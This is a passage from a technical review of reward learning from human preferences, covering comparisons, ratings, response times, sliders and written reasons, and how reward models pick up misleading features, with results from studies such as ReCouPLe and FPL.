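Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose Φ is 10 when the cup is over the far half of the desk and 0 otherwise. With γ close to 1, the arm gains about 10 points for crossing the middle and loses 10 for crossing back, so it earns no net reward by moving back and forth. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state. All trajectories with the same start therefore shift by the same amount and keep their order.

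Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for a new reward function $R'$ to have the same best policies as the old one. There must be a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. Ψ is the value of each state under the new rewards. The condition allows the rewards for poor actions to change a great deal, as long as those actions stay worse than the best ones.

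The next table shows what unlimited comparisons leave open. "With errors" means that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the program knows β.

| What people compare | What stays open | Enough for the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, with errors | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with errors | Potential shaping with equal Φ at every start, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach | Yes |
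| Segments, without errors | The scale and, in some environments, much more | Not always |
| Gambles over whole trajectories, without errors | The scale, plus everything open for whole trajectories with errors | Yes |

Error-free answers to questions about segments can be the least useful, because they may show only the order of the outcomes. Suppose the robot makes one delivery, which can be fast, slow or end in a spill. Ana gives these outcomes returns of 1, 0.8 and 0, while Ben gives them 1, 0.95 and 0. Both rank the outcomes the same way, so if they make no errors, they give identical answers to every comparison between single deliveries. The robot can either go slowly or hurry and spill one time in ten. Hurrying has an average return of 0.9 for both people, so Ana is better off if the robot hurries and Ben if it goes slowly, but their answers can't show this difference, however many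 comparisons they make.

The environment matters because longer recordings can reveal the difference between Ana and Ben. If one recording could show ten deliveries, Ana would prefer nine fast ones and a spill to ten slow ones, by a total reward of 9 to 8. Ben would prefer the ten slow ones, by 9.5 to 9. Asking each of them to choose between a slow delivery and a fast one with a one-in-ten risk of a spill would also reveal the difference, as in the table's case of gambles.

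The problem has sources other than chance events. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models. Two people can agree on the better response to every prompt, and so give identical comparisons, but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompts matter more.

Asking Ana and Ben for their reasons might not help either. Both could truthfully answer that they like speed but care most about avoiding spills. The program needs a measure of how much more each of them cares about spills than about speed, and people are not good at putting that into words.

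### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

People who sometimes make mistakes can provide this missing information. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person errs more often when two returns are close, so the error rate measures the distance between them:

$$R(B) - R(A) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)}$$

At β = 5, Ana picks the fast delivery over the slow one 73 per cent of the time, and Ben does so 56 per cent of the time. The program can now tell them apart, but it would need about 80 answers to this one question to have only a 5 per cent chance of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same effect more generally. In all three of its test environments, some kinds of irrational behaviour led to better reward estimates than rational behaviour did, if the program modelled the irrationality correctly.

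That condition is demanding, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. An unknown β is harmless if it is the same for every question, because it leaves only the scale of the rewards undetermined. It becomes a problem when reliability varies between questions. Ana might pick the fast delivery 73 per cent of the time because she strongly prefers it, or because she prefers it slightly and paid close attention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons cannot determine both the rewards and a noise level that varies between responses. It proposes collecting two further judgements about each response to serve as fixed reference points.

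*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds habits to the model, such as a tendency to pick one option by default. If habits can differ for every pair, any reward function fits any set of answers. Suppose someone picks B over A 73 per cent of the time, so the log-odds of B over A are 1. B's return might be higher by 1 with no habit involved, or A's return might be higher by 1 while a habit adds 2 to the log-odds of B. A larger neural network or more answers of the same kind cannot settle which is true, so learning the reward requires an outside restriction on the habits. For example, if a designer assumes that people's only habit is favouring one side of the screen, showing each pair in both orders would reveal that habit.

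Most studies also compare two clips of equal length, although the theoretical result for segments allows recordings of any length, even a single step compared with an empty recording. When the clips are equally long, adding one point to every step raises both returns equally, so no answer changes. The extra point is harmless when all attempts last equally long, but if an attempt ends when the cup reaches the far side of the desk, it can give the arm a higher return for taking longer.

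Comparisons can distinguish some reward functions that demonstrations cannot. Suppose a robot's action earns a reward of 1 nine times in ten and otherwise causes a bump, for a reward of −5, so its average reward is 0.4. A demonstrator's behaviour depends only on this average, so it fits equally well with a reward of 0.4 for both outcomes. If the robot then moves to a slippery floor where the action causes a bump three times in ten, the true average drops to −0.8, but the mistaken reward function still gives 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. People who compare recordings can see whether a bump happened, so their choices can separate the two reward functions.

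### Sentences as choices from a larger set

A program that uses comparisons together with other feedback needs a common way to interpret a click and a sentence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar{R}(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta \bar{R}(c')}}$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, and $\bar{R}(c)$ is the average return of the trajectories that option $c$ stands for. For a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories shown, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. For a sentence, it contains every instruction the person might have given, and the program must determine which trajectories fit each instruction, a step called *grounding*.

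Suppose the arm can follow only trajectories A, B, C and D, and a person with weights of 1 for speed and 2 for clearance can give one of four instructions.

| Instruction | Trajectories that fit | Average return | Probability (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep away from the laptop" | B, C | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| "Be quick" | A, C | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| "Slow down" | B, D | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| "Go closer to the laptop" | A, D | 1.0 | 0.01 |

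A choice among four instructions can carry up to two bits, twice as much as a comparison, but in practice it may carry less. Suppose the program only needs to find out whether this person's weights are 1 and 2 or the reverse, and considers both equally likely. The instruction provides 0.19 bits on average, while a choice between A and B provides 0.51. The instruction provides less because each one covers a mixture of good and bad trajectories, so their average returns are closer together than the returns of A and B. This calculation assumes that people are equally reliable with both kinds of feedback, which may not be true.

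The larger set also helps the program infer what people mean. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey this instruction, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. To make this inference, the program has to assume which other sentences the person considered, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong reward. A comparison includes the exact option the person rejected, so the program doesn't have to assume it.

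Once each kind of feedback has a probability, the program can multiply the probabilities, just as it does for several comparisons. It can also use information gain to decide which kind to request next, taking into account how much of the person's time each kind needs. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, it was best to request demonstrations early on, when the program knew little, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. *MAVRL* (2026) applies the same principle to neural networks and reports that learning from several kinds of feedback together improved the recovered rewards and the robustness of the policies.

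### Saying how much without words

People can also show how strongly they prefer something without explaining why. The simplest way is to add a third answer, "about equal", which raises the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. An error-free tie between A and B would fix $w$ at 0.44, whereas a choice only shows whether $w$ is above or below 0.44.

Wilde and colleagues replace the buttons with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. In their model, the slider position is the difference in returns divided by the largest difference between any two trajectories, although some people may reach the end of the slider sooner. For a person with $w = 0.67$, the position for A against B is 0.43 towards B. If the slider moves in steps of 0.1, an error-free answer of 0.4 narrows $w$ to between 0.62 and 0.68, while a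 plain choice would narrow it only to between 0.44 and 1. For C against D, everyone pushes the slider all the way to C, so even a perfect answer gives no information about $w$, while a reason does.

Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in a driving simulation with ten features. After 20 questions, they scored how well the learned weights aligned with the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

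| How the program chose questions | Three-way choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| By largest possible regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| By information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

"Regret" here is the return a person would lose if the robot planned with the wrong weights. A slider with random questions did about as well as a three-way choice with questions chosen by information gain, and combining the slider with chosen questions did better than either.

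The evidence from people is weaker. Wilde and colleagues asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a Fetch robot how to serve a drink, with ten questions per method. Learning from slider answers gave better predictions of how people would answer new slider questions. But participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found three-way choices slightly easier. They also placed the slider less precisely than the simulated drivers did. After pilot trials, the researchers assumed a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in simulation.

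Response time requires no extra effort, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold $a$. If $c$ is 1 when the person chooses B and −1 when they choose A, and $t$ is the time the decision takes, then

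$$\frac{R(B)-R(A)}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Decision time is most useful for strong preferences, where choices hardly vary. With $a = 1$, doubling the difference in returns from 2 to 4 raises the probability of choosing B only from 98 to 99.97 per cent, but it cuts the average decision time from 0.48 to 0.25 seconds. In simulations based on three sets of human choices, adding decision times helped the program find a person's favourite option more often. Decision times added little when preferences were weak.

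The model assumes that people take a constant amount of time to take in a question and that they pay attention throughout. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for robot videos, since some clips take longer to understand than others. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) partly addresses this with a loss function designed to keep small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned reward.

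*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It ranks one person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. On artificial data, this matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. On real comparisons of text, response time did not help, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Agreement among four annotators was a better sign of preference strength, and using it matched ordinary training on a separate benchmark with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. In small tests on simulated movement and driving tasks, with strengths computed from the true rewards, policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

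### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested pairwise comparisons and five other kinds of feedback under the same conditions. The other five were ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three driving problems. For each task, a program with access to the true reward generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback.

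The program grouped similar combinations of state and action into clusters, then gave the reward model each cluster's average combination and average reward. These averages served as the descriptions, in place of sentences. Comparing two descriptions showed only which cluster had the higher reward.

Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. When Metz and colleagues added errors, descriptions also kept more of their agreement with the true reward than ratings and ordinary comparisons did. These results challenge the common assumption that comparisons are the best kind of feedback, but they are weak evidence for asking people to explain their choices, because the descriptions gave a numerical reward for each of 10,000 situations, far more than any person could supply in words.

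The success of comparisons between descriptions is more revealing, because each comparison still carries at most one bit. These comparisons concern single moments, whereas the ordinary ones covered segments of up to 50 steps, so the reward model did not have to work out which step made the difference. Part of the advantage may therefore come from more precise questions rather than richer answers. The advantage may not carry over to people, who would have to judge an average of many situations that might never occur. Christiano and colleagues found that single frames worked much worse than short clips.

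Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the robot performed. Reward models that agreed poorly with the true reward still produced nearly expert policies for a simulated humanoid. This fits the theory, in which very different reward functions can share the same best policy. For a four-legged robot, even close agreement led to mediocre policies, which shows that a nearly correct reward may still be hard to learn from.

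Combining all six kinds of feedback did not reliably help. Averaging their reward models matched the best single kind on a running robot, but on a walking robot it did no better than the six kinds did on average. In earlier trials on the running robot, leaving out corrections, the weakest kind, improved the combinations. Programs generated all of this feedback, so the experiments cannot show which kind people would give most accurately or with the least effort.

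## When the reward model tracks the wrong feature

A reward model can fit every answer and still learn the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. In each pair of recordings, one shows the arm picking up a large red box and the other shows it picking up a small blue box. The person always chooses the large one. A reward model that scores redness fits these answers as well as one that scores size. If the arm later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, a policy trained on the redness reward will pick up the small one. This problem is called *causal confusion*, and it also produced the endless rallies in Pong.

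If the large box is red and the small box is blue in every training pair, more answers about such pairs can't correct a reward model that tracks redness instead of size. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of size and redness, with weights $w_s$ and $w_r$, and each feature differs by 1 between the two boxes. The returns then differ by $w_s + w_r$ in every pair, so the answers determine only the sum of the weights. After the boxes swap colours, the difference is $w_s - w_r$. If the sum is 2, the model gives the large blue box a 0.88 probability of being preferred when all the weight is on size and 0.12 when it is all on redness. Training that starts with equal weights changes both by the same amount at each step, so both end at 1 and the model gives each box a probability of 0.5.

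The result is worse if the irrelevant feature varies more. Suppose the program records redness on a scale three times as wide as the one for size. If both weights start at zero, the weight on redness grows three times as fast as the weight on size. It also multiplies a difference three times as large, so redness contributes nine times as much to the score as size does. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, suggest that this is one reason robots trained on pooled recordings ignore their instructions. The camera images differ more between collections than the instructions do.

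### Right about the comparisons, wrong about the task

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. Its three main tasks were simulations of an arm reaching for a point, a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward, mixed in different amounts of random action, and recorded 324 trajectories. A program with access to the true reward then compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a neural network on these, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of other trajectories, and used its scores to train a new policy.

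| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy earned a higher return under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (277 versus 124 in the feeding task), so the failures did not come from poor policy training.

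In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the face, but a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth has a signed distance of −10, which is lower than the 0 at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, the better recordings had slightly higher joint speeds, and the network gave speed a small positive value. The trained arm folded up and spun, reaching speeds far above any in the recordings.

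New comparisons could not expose these mistakes because they came from the same kind of recordings as the old ones. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best one, but a model with an apparently low error can still produce a very bad policy. This happens mainly because policy training moves the robot into situations that the data did not cover.

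Tien and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success at feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 per cent, but success at reaching rose only from 4 to 5 to 10 per cent, and success at scratching stayed close to zero. On a simulated running robot, the learned reward was clearly wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with the larger sets. The researchers attributed this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly.

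More comparisons can help a great deal, but raters working at the speed of those in the 2017 experiments would need 44 to 73 hours to label the largest set. That set also contains less information than its 52,326 answers suggest. A complete ranking of 324 trajectories carries at most about 2,240 bits, so most of the answers followed from others. And if hardly any recording showed a spoon behind the head, the network could learn little about that case from any of them.

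In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs worked better than adding more preference answers. The more joint angles and joint speeds the researchers removed, the better the policy did. This did not help with feeding, where the network needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Scratching improved only when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which inputs matter. Hwang and colleagues later did something similar for demonstrations, using masks derived from spoken-style instructions.

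Leaving out a relevant input was just as harmful. In a separate feeding test, the reward model received no information about where the food was. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model had that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though it could not observe the food.

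Mistaken answers made causal confusion worse, but the usual check, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, did not reveal this. When a simulated judge with a rationality coefficient of 1 answered fewer than 3 per cent of comparisons wrongly, the reward model was at least as accurate as with a perfect judge, but the policies were much worse. Adding more comparisons with the same error rate seemed to do further harm. The errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, under which unlimited comparisons are in theory enough to find the best policy if they cover every situation, which these did not.

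Christiano and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy changed. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, each time comparing ten new trajectories from the current policy with one another and with the old ones. The reward model's accuracy stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. They call the test preliminary, and each round changed the existing reward model only slightly, so a better version of the idea might still work.

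### Using the reason as a direction

The program in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, called ReCouPLe, uses a short written reason to decide which part of a trajectory should explain the choice. A neural network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$, both of the same length as $\phi(\tau)$. The return is the dot product of trajectory and task:

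$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$$

ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's list into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Taking the dot product of each part with $\theta$ splits the return as well, into $r_{\parallel}$, which the reason accounts for, and $r_{\perp}$, which covers everything else. Training then minimises two main losses. In the stricter version of the method, they are

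$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\parallel}(\text{chosen}) - r_{\parallel}(\text{rejected}))}}, \qquad L_{\text{equal}} = \bigl(r_{\perp}(\text{chosen}) - r_{\perp}(\text{rejected})\bigr)^2$$

The first term applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the part of the return that the reason accounts for. The second pushes the remaining parts of the two returns towards equality, so that nothing else can explain the choice. The third limits the share of the total return that the reason can account for, because the network could otherwise attribute all of it to the reason.

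Suppose that, early in training, the model scores the large red box 2.0 higher than the small blue one, with 0.8 of the difference coming from the reason, "the box is larger", and 1.2 from everything else, which here is colour. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.88. If the colours are swapped, the difference becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the model favours the small box. The second loss is 1.2² = 1.44, and training reduces it by shrinking the colour part. If that part falls to 0.2 while the part from the reason grows to 2.0, the large box wins by 2.2 before the swap and by 1.8 after it.

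This has a weakness because the language model has never seen the boxes. If every large box were red, the trajectory network could encode redness along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy all the losses. ReCouPLe therefore also needs tasks that pair the same reason with different colours. The researchers trained it on groups of two or more tasks at a time.

### The colour-swap test

Their main test used four simulated tasks in which an arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. For each task, a program made 1,000 comparisons between a trajectory that handled the larger cube and one that handled the smaller, and gave the larger cube's size as the reason for preferring the first. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward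 model gave the higher return to the trajectory with the larger cube. The table shows the results for picking, for reward models that received the cubes' colours, sizes and positions as numbers and for ones that received camera images. The version trained on images used 500 comparisons per task.

| Training method | Number of tasks | From numbers | From images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 1 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
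| Comparisons alone | 2 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Comparisons alone | 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Extra loss on reasons | 2 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Extra loss on reasons | 4 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 4 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Guessing would score 0.50. A score of 0.54 is expected if training split the credit between size and colour, while 0.17 means the model mostly followed colour and chose the wrong cube five times in six. Comparing methods trained on the same two tasks gives the fairest measure of what reasons added. In that comparison, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.82 with numbers and from 0.17 to 0.71 with images.

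The "extra loss on reasons" uses the same words in a simpler way. It keeps the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and adds another that trains the network to place the chosen trajectory further along the direction of the reason. Colour can still influence the return, and the gain was small except with images and four tasks. ReCouPLe's advantage seems to come from its second loss. Without it, average accuracy after the swap fell from 0.87 to 0.73 in the two-task test with numbers. All the methods received a task description that mentioned the larger cube, so having the right word in the input was not enough.

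Reasons did not help in every case. On the pulling task with numerical inputs, a reward model trained without reasons on comparisons from all four tasks reached an accuracy of 0.91, while ReCouPLe, which uses reasons, reached 0.86. There was little confusion to correct there. With image inputs there was much more, and ReCouPLe raised accuracy on pulling from 0.59 to 0.98.

On the picking task with numbers, 200 comparisons per task with reasons gave higher accuracy than 2,000 without. Increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.69 without reasons and from 0.73 to 0.91 with them. People would not have to explain every choice, since accuracy was still 0.78 when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. Replacing the single reason with 16 different phrasings, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", slightly improved the result.

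A looser version of ReCouPLe only requires the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference on everything else. It did worse when size was the only reason, but better in a test with four or five different reasons per task. In that test, the better attempts at one task had a blue background and the worse ones had a grey background, while a second task had the opposite. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, a model trained on comparisons alone scored 0.37 and 0.23 on the two tasks, and the looser version scored 0.79 and 0.90.

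In all of these tests, a program wrote the reasons from the true reward. None were mistaken or invented after the fact, and none wrongly named the colour as the cause. Real people could give reasons with any of these faults. The tests were also entirely in simulation, so they show how much a good reason helps a reward model but not how often people would give one.

### Swapping what the person left out

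When the program has a list of hand-made features, it can use a reason more directly. Peng and colleagues' *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* does this by swapping the features that the person doesn't mention between the two options. If someone chooses a large red box over a small blue one "because it is larger", the program adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one, so it in effect trains on the colour-swap test. The original pair constrains $w_s + w_r$, the sum of the weights on size and redness, and the new pair constrains $w_s - w_r$. The weights that fit both pairs best have $w_r = 0$.

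Peng and colleagues exchanged the values of the unmentioned features only within the pair, which assumes that those differences did not matter to that choice. They had also considered giving these features any possible value, which would have assumed that the features never matter to the person.

Their method also asks people to compare the options one feature at a time, for instance which mushroom has the better colour. The method adds a second Bradley–Terry loss for these answers, and weighting the two losses equally worked best. In simulated tests with six mushroom features, the exchanges and the feature questions each helped on their own, and using both worked best. The advantage over plain comparisons was largest when only one feature affected the reward and the other five could mislead a reward model. In the flight-booking test, GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions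 that real people had written, so the results include the effect of any mistakes it made.

The researchers divided 36 online participants into three groups of 12, each of which answered 30 questions about mushrooms. People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer than those who only chose between mushrooms. People who also described the important features did not take significantly longer. Since they had more to do, the small group size is a more likely explanation than any benefit of describing features. The researchers had also taught everyone to apply a scoring rule, so participants knew the right reasons and did not have to work out their own.

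Features are easy to exchange in a list but hard to exchange in a video, because a program would have to generate realistic footage of a robot handling a box of another colour. The extra loss in the colour-swap test adapted this method to trajectories without hand-made features but left out the exchanges, so its modest results are not evidence against them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shows how generated data can replace the exchanges when the examples are text. A language model rewrites an answer to change mainly one quality that matters, and the reward model trains on the results. It also trains on pairs marked as ties, from which it learns to ignore differences that don't matter.

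### Breaking the link without words

Supporters of comparisons alone can reply that the red box is a problem with the recordings, not the question. If the colour of each box were random, every comparison would have an even chance of contradicting the colour explanation, and the chance that it still fitted after ten comparisons would be about one in a thousand. Random variation would also rule out many false explanations at once. If 1,000 irrelevant features varied independently, the chance that any of them fitted 20 error-free comparisons would also be about one in a thousand. A neural network can combine features in many more ways, so it would need more answers, but the calculation suggests that varying the recordings matters more than collecting a large number of comparisons.

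The colour-swap results give this reply some support. Going from one task to four raised the accuracy on picking of the reward model trained on comparisons alone from 0.54 to 0.71, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. But four tasks also meant four times as many comparisons. Two tasks with 2,000 comparisons each, the same total, reached 0.69, so the extra tasks may have added little beyond the extra comparisons.

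Clearer evidence that variety can break a false link comes from policies trained by imitation, without any reward model. Xing and colleagues trained a robot arm on recordings in which each of two camera positions always appeared with its own object and instruction. When they swapped the camera positions, the arm often did the wrong task and succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Adding recordings of a third object from both positions raised success to 75 per cent. But variety helped only if it was independent of the task. In a simulation, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten, with no position shared between tasks, reduced success to zero.

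A program can also create the variety it needs by redesigning the scene before it asks a question, as in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). For each possible scene, the program draws several sets of weights from its belief, works out the best trajectory under each, and finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would give the most information. It then searches for the scene with the best such pair. For the toy box, it would paint the large box blue, because only then would a robot rewarded for size behave differently from one rewarded for redness. In simulated tasks such as delivery over different kinds of ground, the method learned rewards more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants in a user study reported a lower mental workload. The program needs a list of the parts of a scene it can change and the features that might matter.

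Choosing useful pairs to compare is harder when they must come from existing recordings. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since good recordings end with the agent standing still at its goal, a reward model can learn to reward calm water. Choosing pairs one at a time by volume removal or information gain often worked no better than ordinary preference learning.

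Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, chooses the recording whose place in a complete ranking would be most informative, and uses pairwise preferences to find that place. Placing a recording shows how it compares with every other one in the ranking. On the simplest task, IMPEC's average return was 18.1, compared with 12.9 for ordinary preference learning and 7.3 for information gain. It had the highest average on five of the six tasks, although Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC can succeed only if some recordings contradict the false link, for example by showing an agent that stops in the wrong place.

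A program can also settle the reason before the person answers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations and use the variation in them to detect which features the person neglected. Someone who shows an arm how to carry coffee may have kept it away from the laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to a person. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. It then asks for a comparison and tells the user to attend only to the distance from the person. The probability of each answer includes only the features in that request:

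$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \sum_{f \in U} w_f\,(\Phi_f(B) - \Phi_f(A))}}$$

Here $U$ is the set of neglected features and $\Phi_f$ is the total of feature $f$ along a trajectory. The user still only picks one of two trajectories, but the program can attribute the choice to specific features.

In simulation, correcting the starting belief in this way improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent with few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the instruction to the user each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The method relies on people being able to ignore everything in the recording except the feature they are asked to judge. If someone told to judge only the distance from the person also reacts to a tilting cup, the program will attribute that reaction to distance.

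## What people are judging when they choose

A person told to judge only how close a robot comes to a bystander has a clear standard. Most studies ask only which behaviour is better, so the person has to decide how much each quality counts and whether to judge the outcome or the robot's decisions. If people decide these things differently from one pair to the next, or from one another, no single reward function will fit all their answers, however many the program collects.

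### One verdict on several qualities

Suppose a robot arm has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. To choose the better attempt, a person must decide how much hygiene matters compared with not dropping the toast, and may decide differently the next time. The example comes from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, in which Torne, Mahajan and colleagues let people give preferences without choosing an overall winner.

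With their method, FPL, people watch two complete attempts side by side, name the criteria that matter, and pick the better attempt on each criterion. They can also call the attempts equivalent, in which case the program discards that judgement. The loss for one pair of attempts adds up a Bradley–Terry term for every criterion:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(\text{chosen}_k \,\mid\, l_k) \,-\, r(\text{rejected}_k \,\mid\, l_k)\right)}}$$

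Here $l_k$ is the wording of criterion $k$, and $r(\tau \mid l)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$ on criterion $l$. In the cup example, A would win on speed and B on clearance, and the two judgements would train separate scores instead of giving a single score conflicting training signals. The reward model is a *vision-language model*, a neural network trained on images and text together, which helps it treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as much the same criterion.

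The policy also uses a separate score for each criterion. It starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy built on a vision-language model and steered by written instructions. The program scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of criteria, rescales each score so that 0 is average, and writes the scores into the instruction. A quick but untidy attempt at folding shorts might get the instruction "fold the shorts, alignment: −1.0, fast: 1.2". The policy learns to reproduce each attempt from its instruction, so bad attempts are useful too. The operator can then ask for high scores on every criterion, and people can compare the new attempts in another round.

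Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four tasks with a real Franka arm, running each method 20 times per task. Two of the rival methods used the same kind of policy but learned from a single overall choice per pair. One had as many pairs as FPL, and the other had more, to make up for getting only one judgement from each. Filtered imitation copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, and uses no preferences.

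| Task | Filtered imitation | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

FPL led the next best method, filtered imitation, by an average of 38 percentage points, and the better of the two preference methods by 41. The cube task inflates the 41-point lead because the operator changes the target bowl between attempts, and a single score for overall quality cannot express which bowl to use. Without the cube task, FPL still leads the version with more pairs by 34 points.

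On the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and made about 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Many labels were synonyms, and the researchers could group them into six topics, such as speed, hygiene and plating quality. The toast policy used five criteria. On the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance, so only the toast task tests whether people can supply their own criteria. Most of the evidence concerns judging several criteria separately.

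Labelling was 1.85 times as fast per judgement as with overall choices, because people watched a pair once and then made several judgements about it. A pair with five judgements still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one, so it is fairer to compare FPL with the overall-choice method that was given more pairs. On the toast task, that method was given 1,492 overall choices, which would have taken longer to collect than FPL's judgements, and it succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts.

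### Where the gain comes from

The simulated tasks make it easier to separate the labels' effect from the policy's. In the first, an arm had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time after 70 overall choices, 79 per cent after 350, and 84 per cent with FPL, which used 350 judgements (70 pairs, each judged on five criteria). So about half of FPL's 11-point advantage over 70 overall choices disappears when the number of judgements is equal. The remaining 5 points could be chance, since each figure averages three training runs and has a standard error of 4 to 9 points.

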